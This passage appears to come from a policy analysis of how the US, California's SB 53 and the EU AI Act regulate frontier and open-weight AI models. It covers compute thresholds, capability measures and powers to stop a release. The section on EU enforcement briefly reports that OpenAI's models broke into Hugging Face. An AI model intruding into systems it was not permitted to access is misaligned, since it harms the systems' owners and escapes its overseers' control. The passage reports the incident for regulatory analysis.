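This exemption covers the models that most need early testing, because their release can't be undone. One defense is that American open models were weaker than the best closed ones. 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that open models might face review later if their abilities jump. But if nobody submits them for testing, the government may learn of the jump only after the weights are public.

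The White House has not published the framework. In October, Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and noted that outsiders still could not tell which models it covered. Companies may find it hard to decline a voluntary request from a government that can hurt them in other ways, and executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky.

Federal policy could also weaken SB 53. Pillsbury reported in June that members of both parties had circulated a draft bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

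### How well computing measures danger

Both the EU and California use the amount of computing in a model's training as a stand-in for danger, partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, which is evidence that computing is a poor stand-in (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes the later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models therefore seem to fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, though a reply to that post suggests that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may still meet it.

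The problem is at least as serious for open-weight models. By the rule of thumb above, Ergo, which uses 55 billion weights at a time, would need about 300 trillion tokens of basic training to reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. Later training adds to the total, but Ergo is probably still below that threshold. It would reach the EU's threshold at about 30 trillion tokens, so it could be above or below that one.

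McCandlish wants the American threshold lowered to 10^25, which Anthropic has proposed since June. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks it trains more efficiently, and Anthropic deserves some credit for seeking stricter rules on itself. But a lower threshold would help only temporarily. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a tenfold cut would offset about two years of progress.

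Another measure is how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed using it to set common limits, and Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan points out that the measure ignores everything a model learns in later training. It would therefore have missed most of the difference between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, which share a base model.

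Direct tests of dangerous abilities would be better, despite their faults. The EU can already use them to designate a model below its threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

### Whether the law can stop a release

The EU doesn't require a licence to publish weights. A developer has to notify the Commission about a systemic-risk model but doesn't have to wait for approval. However, the Commission can evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $200 billion in revenue could be fined up to $6 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for one violation.

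Using these powers in time is harder. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Both companies can still change or switch off the models concerned.

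In June 2026, the US government stopped an AI model using export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, rather than a law written for AI. Anthropic suspended the model, Claude Fable 5, but disputed the security concerns behind the order (Montti, 2026, *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

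The order worked because Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. No government order can recall published weights.
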